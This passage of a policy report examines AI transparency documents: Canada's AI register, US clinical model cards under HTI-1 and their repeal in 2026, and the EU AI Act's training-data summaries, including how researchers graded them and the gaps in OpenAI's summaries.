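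This evidence comes from a small group of volunteers. The vendors had chosen to take part in a scheme that promotes disclosure, and those who stay away might disclose even less. The researchers, who volunteered with the coalition, also found many of their interviewees through it. More importantly, the study did not follow any purchase to its end, so it can't show whether a sheet ever led an agency to reject a product or negotiate better terms, or whether products with detailed sheets worked better after purchase.

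### Registers that governments fill in about their own systems

A FactSheet describes a product for sale, so residents can't learn from it whether their city uses the product. Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use, and the officials who use those systems fill in the entries. These officials have no product to sell, but they may still want to make a project look successful.

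Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it for *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted the answers in fields with standard categories, then read the descriptions for what departments wrote about the technology, the procedures around it and the judgement of the staff who use it. One researcher did the first round of classification and refined it with the other three, but the team did not measure how often its members agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

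The register includes only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees. Departments were still developing 44 per cent of the systems and had put 39 per cent into regular use. They had built 43 per cent themselves and obtained 38 per cent from vendors, with Microsoft alone supplying 46 systems. About 21 per cent use personal information, and another 24 per cent of entries do not specify the system's data practices.

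Standard categories make these counts possible. A journalist could use the register to work out how far the government depends on Microsoft, which nobody could learn from a collection of vendors' FactSheets. But the register gives much less information about how a system affects people. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. A traveller might want to know whether an officer can ignore a flag, but the register contains almost nothing on how officers review the results.

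Das and colleagues found similar gaps throughout. Departments rarely described how they train staff to recognise a system's mistakes, and many entries mentioned no risks or limitations. Others gave only a vague condition, such as one saying that a tool verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met". The researchers also could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool for processing visa applications, although it may be listed under another name.

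The paper treats these omissions as a sign that the government wants people to see AI as a reliable tool rather than as part of a decision someone could contest. It offers no direct evidence of that intention, since the researchers read the register but did not interview the officials who designed it or filled it in. A simpler explanation for many of the omissions is that the register had no field for the information. The government also hoped the register would help departments avoid duplicating each other's work, and a name, a description and a vendor are enough for that.

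The Canadian government had promised more, however. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* lists what the register would include. The table compares these items with the closest fields that Das and colleagues describe.

| Information promised | Closest field in the first register |
|---|---|
| What data the system uses, and how | Data sources |
| How the developer trained the model | None |
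| Quality assurance | None |
| Accountability | Responsible organisation, developer and vendor |
| Measures of success | Results, often the benefits a department expects |
| Finding and reducing bias | None |
| Privacy and security | Whether the system uses banks of personal information |

In June 2026, the Government of Canada marked the commitment complete. It cited as evidence a public consultation on how to improve the next version. A report on the responses was due in the autumn.

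Canada already requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results, which could fill some of these gaps. But an earlier study cited by Das and colleagues found published assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not have needed an assessment, because the requirement does not cover every use of AI.

The US federal government has also had trouble completing its AI inventories. GAO checked the inventories of 23 civilian agencies against the official requirements and recommended that 15 of the agencies add missing information. The federal inventory has since grown from 1,757 uses of AI in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

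A San Francisco law combines the two kinds of document by requiring both departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about AI that the city uses, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. This division of work is sensible because the vendor is more likely to know how it tested the product, while the department knows what its staff do with the output. The law exempts tools used only for internal administration or cybersecurity. The same exemption would probably remove many of the entries in Canada's register.

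## Model cards for clinical software: required from 2025, dropped in 2026

American cities learn about their vendors' software mostly by asking, but hospitals have had more help from a federal rule. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record software to describe their predictive tools under 31 headings, known as source attributes. These tools include sepsis alerts, which warn staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening response to infection, and scores that estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital soon after discharge. Officials called the completed headings a "model card", after the voluntary template for AI models. They have now repealed the requirement, which ends on 28 December 2026.

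### How certification made the card compulsory

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for software that stores patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Medicare is the federal health insurer for older people. According to HHS (2023), more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified software.

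The HTI-1 rule, which introduced the 31 attributes, appeared in the Federal Register in January 2024. ONC first proposed 14 attributes, according to Akin's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* (2024), and arranged the final 31 in nine categories.

| Category | Attributes | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, source of funding, what the tool produces |
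| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data covers, and whether the tool uses facts such as race or age |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, how and on which patients |
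| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data, and any studies of patients' health |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone rechecks accuracy and fairness, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

ONC already had a shorter list for older kinds of decision support, such as reminders based on a published guideline. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the list's four items are the citation behind the advice, the developer, the source of funding and the release date. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the attributes up to date.

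### Fixed headings, open answers

HTI-1 was much less vague than the EU's requirement for a "sufficiently detailed summary", because every developer had to address the same 31 topics. But ONC set no minimum length for an answer and no standard for the evidence supporting it. It required a "plain language description", which developers could show directly on the screen, after a click or on a linked page.

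Developers could also choose how to measure accuracy. A common measure for such tools is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the tool gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A hospital can't tell from this value, even one as high as 0.85, how many alerts its nurses will receive or how many will be false.

For some attributes, including everything under external validation, a developer could indicate that it had no information. This was lenient but still helpful, because a hospital that saw "not available" beside external validation knew that the vendor had no outside test to show, which the hospital would not have learned from a sales brochure.

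After many people objected to the breadth of the original proposal, ONC limited the rule to predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of its own certified software, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A hospital's sepsis alert therefore needed a card if it came from the record vendor, but not if it came from a rival company.

### Two outside forms

ONC specified headings but no layout, which outside bodies then provided. In 2020, researchers at Duke University designed a one-page Model Facts label for doctors and nurses. It resembles a medicine label, with directions, warnings and a summary of performance. ONC cited the label in HTI-1, and the Duke team later revised it to match the 31 attributes.

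The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, wrote a longer form called the Applied Model Card and announced a registry for completed cards. The companies that make the disclosures helped write this template, as Edelman's theory would predict, but so did their health-system customers, who have reason to want detailed answers.

The table below matches six source attributes to sections of CHAI's card and fills them in twice for an invented sepsis alert, with boilerplate in the third column and answers a hospital could use in the fourth.

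| Source attribute | Section of CHAI's card | Boilerplate | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users and role | Uses and directions | Supports clinical teams | Alerts nurses on adult wards, who decide whether to call a doctor |
| Known limits | Warnings | Does not replace clinical judgement | Never tested on children or pregnant patients |
| Training data | Trust ingredients | Large and diverse US dataset | 210,000 adult admissions to three teaching hospitals, 2018 to 2021 |
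| External validation | Key metrics | Validated at partner sites | A university team tested it on 40,000 admissions to two community hospitals in 2023 |
| Accuracy on outside data | Key metrics | High accuracy | Caught 70 per cent of sepsis cases; one alert in six was correct |
| Monitoring | Trust ingredients | Monitored regularly | The developer repeats the test every six months and sends customers the results |

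Suppose a hospital admits 12,000 adults a year, of whom 600 develop sepsis. If the tool performs as it did in the outside test, it will catch 420 of them and miss 180. One alert in six will be correct, so there will also be 2,100 false alerts. Nurses would get about seven alerts a day, roughly six of them false. A hospital committee can use these figures to decide whether its wards could cope, and can later compare the forecast with what happened. It could do neither with the boilerplate column, although both versions of the card are complete.

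Specific answers also need a reader who understands them. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a tool that hospitals and insurers across the US used to pick patients for extra care. The tool treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients often have less access to care, so less is spent on them, and the tool underestimated how ill they were. An accurate card would have listed future cost as the tool's output, but a reader would have had to understand why that mattered. The list of inputs might even have reassured the reader, because the tool did not use race.

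### Why ONC proposed to drop the cards

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal on 29 December 2025, when developers had been supplying source attributes for less than a year. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025), is part of a wider deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. It gives four main reasons for removing the cards.

The first is that hardly anyone seemed to read the cards. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them while caring for patients. The office added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute, or that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local patients.

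The second is that ONC concluded the expected benefits were "not being realized". When it adopted HTI-1, it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and that for sepsis alone this could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

The office also accepted developers' complaint that they faced strict duties while other companies selling similar AI tools did not. It had tried to cover more of those tools in 2023, but acknowledged that its legal powers were limited. Narrowing HTI-1 in response to other objections had helped create this complaint.

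Finally, developers had reported that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. The office cited this argument along with President Trump's orders to cut regulation and to review measures taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked. ONC had cited Biden's order when it adopted HTI-1, but it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden issued the order.

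Much of this evidence came from the companies that had to write the cards. For the claim about busy clinicians, the proposal cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents developers of health-record software. The letter listed suggestions for deregulation and came less than four months after the requirement took effect. Developers probably know how their customers use the software, but they had an obvious interest in ending the requirement.

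### The objections

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied in the state's letter that hospitals do want this information. In August 2022 his office began an inquiry into how healthcare providers deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the vendor's judgement that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this reduced the bias.

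The letter also cites more than 150 responses from CHAI members in March 2025, about 90 per cent of which rated AI transparency as important. It adds that CHAI used its model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial.

None of this directly answers ONC's point about use. The California inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the cards, so its findings mainly show why hospitals might need them. Members of a coalition that promotes responsible AI are also likely to approve of transparency whether or not they would open a card. The 36 health systems are better evidence because they did more than answer a survey, but the letter does not describe any decision that a card changed.

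Bonta's argument about existing legal duties is stronger. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in healthcare. Its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. HTI-1 made developers of certified software disclose much of this information. Providers will still have this duty once the repeal takes effect, but the certification rules will no longer require developers to give them the information.

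He also suggested revising the cards if providers found them hard to use. As an example of misleading claims by developers, he cited a 2024 settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI company over what the company had told providers about its products. The case gives hospitals a reason to distrust vendors' claims, but it is a weaker argument for cards, since a company that exaggerates in its advertising could also exaggerate when filling in a source attribute.

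### The final rule

ONC published the final version of HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. ONC says the rule will reduce the burden on developers, give them more time for providers' particular needs and increase competition by making certification easier. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

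ONC originally planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It removed 14, revised seven and left 39 alone, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It still dropped the model card requirements, although most comments on that part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The repeal covers the duties to supply source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. It also removes the paragraph that contained the four older items for guideline-based reminders, so it goes further than undoing HTI-1.

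Pennic puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion in present value, or about $108 million a year. These figures cover all the changes to certification, so they don't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC explained that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many decision tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the nondiscrimination rule puts its duties on hospitals, which depend on vendors for much of the information they need to comply.

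### Whether an unread card is worth requiring

ONC based its claim about readers on a lack of public evidence, but there was little reason to expect such evidence. The cards sat inside software that hospitals use privately, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to report how often staff opened them. The public record would look much the same whether hospitals ignored the cards or consulted them before every purchase. ONC could have tested its claim much better by asking a sample of developers to count visits to the relevant screens, or by asking hospital committees whether a card had ever changed a decision.

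Counting bedside readers also misses the people who can use a card most. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to examine the patient and shouldn't have to read about training data first. A hospital's AI committee might open the same card only twice, before switching the tool on and after an update, but those two readings could affect all 12,000 patients admitted that year. Nonalgorithmic reports that some people who commented on the proposal made this argument, naming governance, procurement and safety teams as the real readers. ONC did mention administrators in its proposal, but it had no better evidence about them than about nurses.

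A disclosure requirement can work even if few people read the documents, as long as it changes what the discloser does. A developer that would have to write "not available" beside external validation has some reason to commission a test. Having to sign pollution reports similarly got some chief executives' attention. But neither side offered evidence that developers tested their tools more because of HTI-1, and a year is a short time to design and run a study and persuade hospitals to change products. It is also too short to judge a ten-year savings forecast.

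There are arguments for repeal besides readership. The rule treated similar tools differently, and ONC lacked the power to extend it to every company. HTI-1's supporters had not shown that the cards improved care, since the $3 billion was a forecast from the same office that later disowned it. Vendors gave thin answers in their FactSheets, and developers under HTI-1 were similarly free to answer vaguely, which is another reason to doubt that the cards helped. A hospital gains little from a requirement that mostly produces sentences like those in the boilerplate column.

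Still, these are mostly arguments for a better card. ONC could have stopped requiring that the card be available to clinicians inside the software and kept it as a document for buyers, with a few compulsory figures such as the share of cases caught and the share of alerts that were correct. In the same proposal, it chose to narrow another requirement instead of removing it. HTI-1 had required software to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of patient data, including telephone numbers, and ONC proposed to limit the list to items that such tools were likely to use.

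### What hospitals can still ask for

CHAI's card and Duke's label do not depend on the rule, so developers can keep completing them and hospitals can demand either one before they buy. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model.

The repeal will leave hospitals with less leverage when they ask vendors for source attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI in health institutions, makes these attributes a required item on the checklist for new clinical tools and says that a vendor who doesn't supply them is breaking federal certification requirements. That already overstated the rule for companies outside the certification programme, and after 28 December it will not be true of any vendor. A large hospital group can still threaten to switch vendors, but a small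 rural hospital may have no other supplier for its record system, so it has more to lose from the repeal.

Hospitals will also have to do more of their own monitoring, which can reveal things that a developer's card would not. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84 per cent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue to obtain Medicare's records of the pilot.

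## The EU's public summary of AI training data

While US officials were preparing to drop model cards for clinical software, the EU began to enforce a compulsory template for AI developers. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to every "provider", meaning any organisation that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Each provider must write a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content "according to a template provided by the AI Office". The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some other paperwork but not from this duty, as the European Commission points out in the notice accompanying its template.

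Under Recital 107, a provider could, for example, list its main datasets, such as large public or private databases, and explain its other sources in a narrative. The recital also states that the template should be simple and allow narrative answers. Narrative answers are easy to write, but much of the filler in vendors' FactSheets is in free-text boxes.

### Who shaped the template

Organisations representing copyright holders had pressed for the duty to publish a summary, according to *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future. Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued that others also had a legitimate interest in training data, including scientists, speakers of smaller languages, groups at risk of discrimination, and people whose personal data a model might have absorbed. In June 2024, before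 the AI Office began its consultation, they published a rival template to serve all of these interests, and they revised it that September.

The AI Office's consultation drew more than 430 responses, and 111 organisations and individuals, including model providers, copyright holders and academics, later commented on the office's plans. The European Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect for new models.

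The Commission's notice recognises all the interests that Open Future and Mozilla had listed, and adds fair competition. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) complain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the final stage took place in private, so they could not work out why the Commission included some fields in the form and omitted others that seem just as reasonable.

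### What the form asks

The first of the form's three sections identifies the provider and the model, and describes the training data as a whole. The provider lists the languages covered, gives the date of the newest data, and ticks one of three size bands for each type of data: text, images, audio and video. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that band could have trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

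The second section covers the sources of the data, and the amount of detail depends on the source.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it has any licences, and for which types of data | Who granted the licences, and for which works |
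| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; a list of the main domain names | Other domain names, and individual pages or works |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which products | How much it used |
| Text or images made by AI | Which models made them, or a general description if the models are not on the market | How much it used |

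A final row covers anything else, such as books the provider scanned itself. In the third section, the provider describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs from AI training and how it removed illegal content.

The Commission varied the detail in this way to protect trade secrets. It asks least about licensed data because the copyright holders signed the licences and know what is in them. This reasoning holds for a newspaper that licensed its own archive, but less well for a novelist whose publisher made the deal. Providers do not have to disclose how they mixed their sources, which they guard closely.

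The field on scraped websites is the most demanding. A provider must list the top 10 per cent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped 3 million sites would publish a list of 300,000. That list would almost certainly include a national newspaper, but probably not a poet's small website. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell people like the poet, on request, whether they scraped a particular site.

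The rule on domain names also has a large gap, because it covers only sites that the provider scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, which the form treats as a public dataset. A developer that took all its web text from there would have to name the archive but not list any websites. The compulsory fields also do not cover material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it.

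### How researchers grade the summaries

The Commission did not explain how to tell a good summary from a bad one, so Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form into 242 checks. For example, an evaluator might check whether a provider names its crawlers, or whether a lay reader could understand its description of them. The evaluator awards 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. Each check has a weight from 1 to 25, so a correctly formatted date counts for much less than a list of websites.

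Every check counts toward one of two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

The usefulness score for the "general information" section of one summary, for a Swiss model called Apertus, makes a convenient example. Four checks appear to have applied. Three have a weight of 5: whether the provider's name identifies a particular organisation, whether the model's name identifies a particular model, and whether the links lead somewhere relevant. The fourth, with a weight of 1, is whether the summary states that the model is still learning from new data. Apertus scored 93.75 per cent, which fits full marks on the first three and none on the last:

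(5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) = 15 ÷ 16 = 93.75%

If Apertus had failed one of the heavier checks instead, it would have scored 11 out of 16, or 68.75 per cent.

The paper describes the overall score as an average of the section scores, but its published figures instead fit the method in the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, which adds up the weighted points and divides them by the maximum possible. One summary has a published usefulness score of 86 per cent, whereas a plain average would give about 70. The weights therefore affect the scores a great deal, and the researchers chose them according to their own view of what is important.

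The scores have other limits. One person graded each summary and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. This is a weaker test than having two people grade separately, as in the FactSheets study. The scoring also treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers for volunteering more, so a provider can get a mediocre grade without breaching the rules. In the section on scraped data, for instance, it can lose marks for not listing the individual works it used, even though the Commission does not require such a list.

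The evaluators have no access to the training data, and their correctness checks assume that an answer is accurate unless something in the summary contradicts it. They had not yet asked copyright holders or other intended readers whether summaries with high usefulness scores were useful to them. Gahntz works for Mozilla, which funded the study, and he had helped write the rival template, so he may expect more detail than the Commission chose to require. But the lab publishes all its checks and weights, so a provider that thinks a grade is unfair can see where it lost marks.

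### The first five summaries

The researchers first searched for summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect. They found four, along with a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as a public summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open project in Poland | 88.0% | 71.1% |
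| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Phi-4 document should have disclosed whether Microsoft had used public data. It stated instead that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which any company could write about any model. The document also omitted the section on user data.

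High scores also need careful interpretation, because they measure how well a provider answered the questions that applied to it. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information, so it could score almost 95 per cent for usefulness without naming anyone who had supplied a picture. A company that had scraped the web would have had much harder questions to answer.

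The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary. Of the four small providers whose summaries the researchers had graded, only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote the paper. It accepted the faults they had found and promised to correct them in its next summary.

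Large developers had little reason to hurry, since they could not face a fine until August 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that each was also waiting for another to publish first. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might stretch this grace period by presenting new models as updates of old ones. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing which of the newer models the duty covered.

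### From five summaries to eighty

Most large developers published their first summaries around when enforcement began. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that typical grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64, and another 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary.

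The table shows the December grades for some of the providers.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Nvidia | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

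Only seven of the 64 summaries got the top grade for usefulness, all from Bria AI or small providers of open models, such as the French company Pleias. These providers often publish their data anyway, and many do not run crawlers, so they can skip the hardest part of the form. Large developers also face lawsuits from copyright holders. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that these lawsuits have given them an incentive to be opaque. Fear of lawsuits leads US companies to lengthen their risk-factor disclosures, because a warning can protect them in court, but a list of scraped websites could only help the copyright holders suing a developer.

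The lab's August review found the same omissions repeatedly. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version they used. The archive's owners periodically release new versions, and a publisher can't check whether its pages were included without knowing which one the provider used. No provider listed the websites it scraped, although the form clearly asks for them. Mistral did not give the name of its crawler, which website owners need in order to block it. Others wrote that they "may" use some method of removing illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they did.

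At least some providers have probably begun to list websites since then. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives four summaries full marks for the usefulness of their answers on scraped data, and the two most heavily weighted checks in that category are whether readers can open the list of domain names and whether they can read it. Two of the four summaries come from Nvidia and Adobe, which suggests that a large company can publish such a list if it wants to.

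The count of missing summaries is less reliable than the grades. Of the 46 summaries listed as missing, 14 are Google's, 6 are Anthropic's and 4 are OpenAI's. But the Commission lets a provider use one summary for several models if the content would be identical, and Google has a single document for a whole family of models. The lab objects that developers can train models in the same family differently, and notes that Anthropic's separate summaries often show important differences. It calls its list preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may be unnecessary, or may exist on a page that nobody has found. The researchers found several summaries only by accident, and have urged the AI Office to host all of them on one site.

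### OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 about four months apart and published a separate summary for each. Both summaries are seven pages long and follow the order of the template. Apart from the model's name, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) differ only in the fields below.

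| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the summary | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Date placed on the EU market | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 |
| Newest data | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Period of crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 |
| Amount of video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| OpenAI models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family | Models including GPT-5.4 |

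The repetition may be reasonable, since OpenAI probably trained the two models on much of the same data. It also makes changes easy to spot, as it does in annual reports. A reader can learn that OpenAI used more video for the later model, but not whether it used slightly more or fifty times as much. OpenAI was also late. Under the Commission's notice, a summary should be published no later than the model, but the one for GPT-5.2 is dated more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began.

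The more serious problem is that the repeated text contains so little information. OpenAI names only Common Crawl under large public datasets, with no version or link. It lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", instead of domain names. A newspaper could not tell from the document whether OpenAI had scraped its site. The instructions in the field for domain names specify the style "example.com", though OpenAI might defend its answer by pointing to the Commission's notice, which at one point describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".

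OpenAI also added a third box to a yes-or-no question about whether the provider has signed commercial licences with copyright holders. It labelled the box "Other (see below)", ticked it, and explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to archives. Its answers about user data are easy to misread. It ticked "no" for training on conversations with the model and "yes" for training on data from its other products, giving ChatGPT as an example. Both answers may be accurate, because nobody could have talked to GPT-5.2 before it existed, but a ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that the model was not trained on ChatGPT data.

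Some of OpenAI's answers are useful. The company names its crawler, GPTBot, and explains how website owners can block it. It also discloses that it used a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude.

The Swiss team behind Apertus, by contrast, filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Its answers on public datasets earned full marks for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 earned 46 and 7 per cent. To get full marks, a provider has to link to each large dataset, give the version, and explain how it chose any part that it used. With those answers, an outsider can download the same data and search it. The comparison slightly favours Apertus, because its team did not have to answer the detailed questions about crawling or user data. But both providers had to answer the question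 about public datasets, and OpenAI could have named a version of Common Crawl in a few words.

Even a complete summary would leave some readers unsatisfied. Orr, who criticises both the EU's and California's training-data laws, argues that a list of sources shows what a developer used but not why. For example, crawlers tend to collect more from older, well-connected sites in English, and nobody outside the companies knows how they choose which pages to fetch. This is a good objection for researchers who study bias, but it matters less to copyright holders, who mainly need to know whether a developer used a particular work.

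### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. The next two articles let it evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The maximum fine for breaking the rules on summaries is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

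The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether particular works were in the training data. Its staff could easily object to a missing list of websites, but they would be much less likely to discover that a list was incomplete unless they demanded the provider's internal records. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if the model's provider has not published a summary, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

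Critics doubt that the office has enough people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But comparing a summary with the form is one of the less demanding tasks, and the Dublin lab has graded 64 summaries with far fewer resources.

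### The requests of August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on informal talks with providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety.

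Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked AI developers how they were complying with EU copyright rules. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. She did not name them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among them. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine for not answering.

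Virkkunen's explanation suggests that the first round was aimed more at providers that stayed silent than at those that gave vague answers. A provider that had filled every box with general phrases and answered the Commission's emails might have avoided that round entirely. This is a sensible start for a small office, but if the office went no further, providers would learn that a completed form is enough. Edelman described US employers learning much the same thing from judges about grievance procedures.

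In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the office was still investigating. The number of summaries had doubled since August, partly because companies that had not published any began to do so. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, the start-up MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The requests may have prompted these, although the start of enforcement alone could have done so. Microsoft also added to the increase by publishing summaries for older models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2.

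### A publisher without evidence

The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the summaries should support compliance with copyright law. It is now reviewing that law, and on 29 September it opened a consultation that covers the use of protected works in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

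A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows why a publisher might need a better summary. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the Court, two of them about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, dated 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to treat both as hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used Like Company's articles to train its models. A publisher would naturally look for such support in a list of scraped domain names. Such a list might not have been enough for this claim, since Szpunar also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

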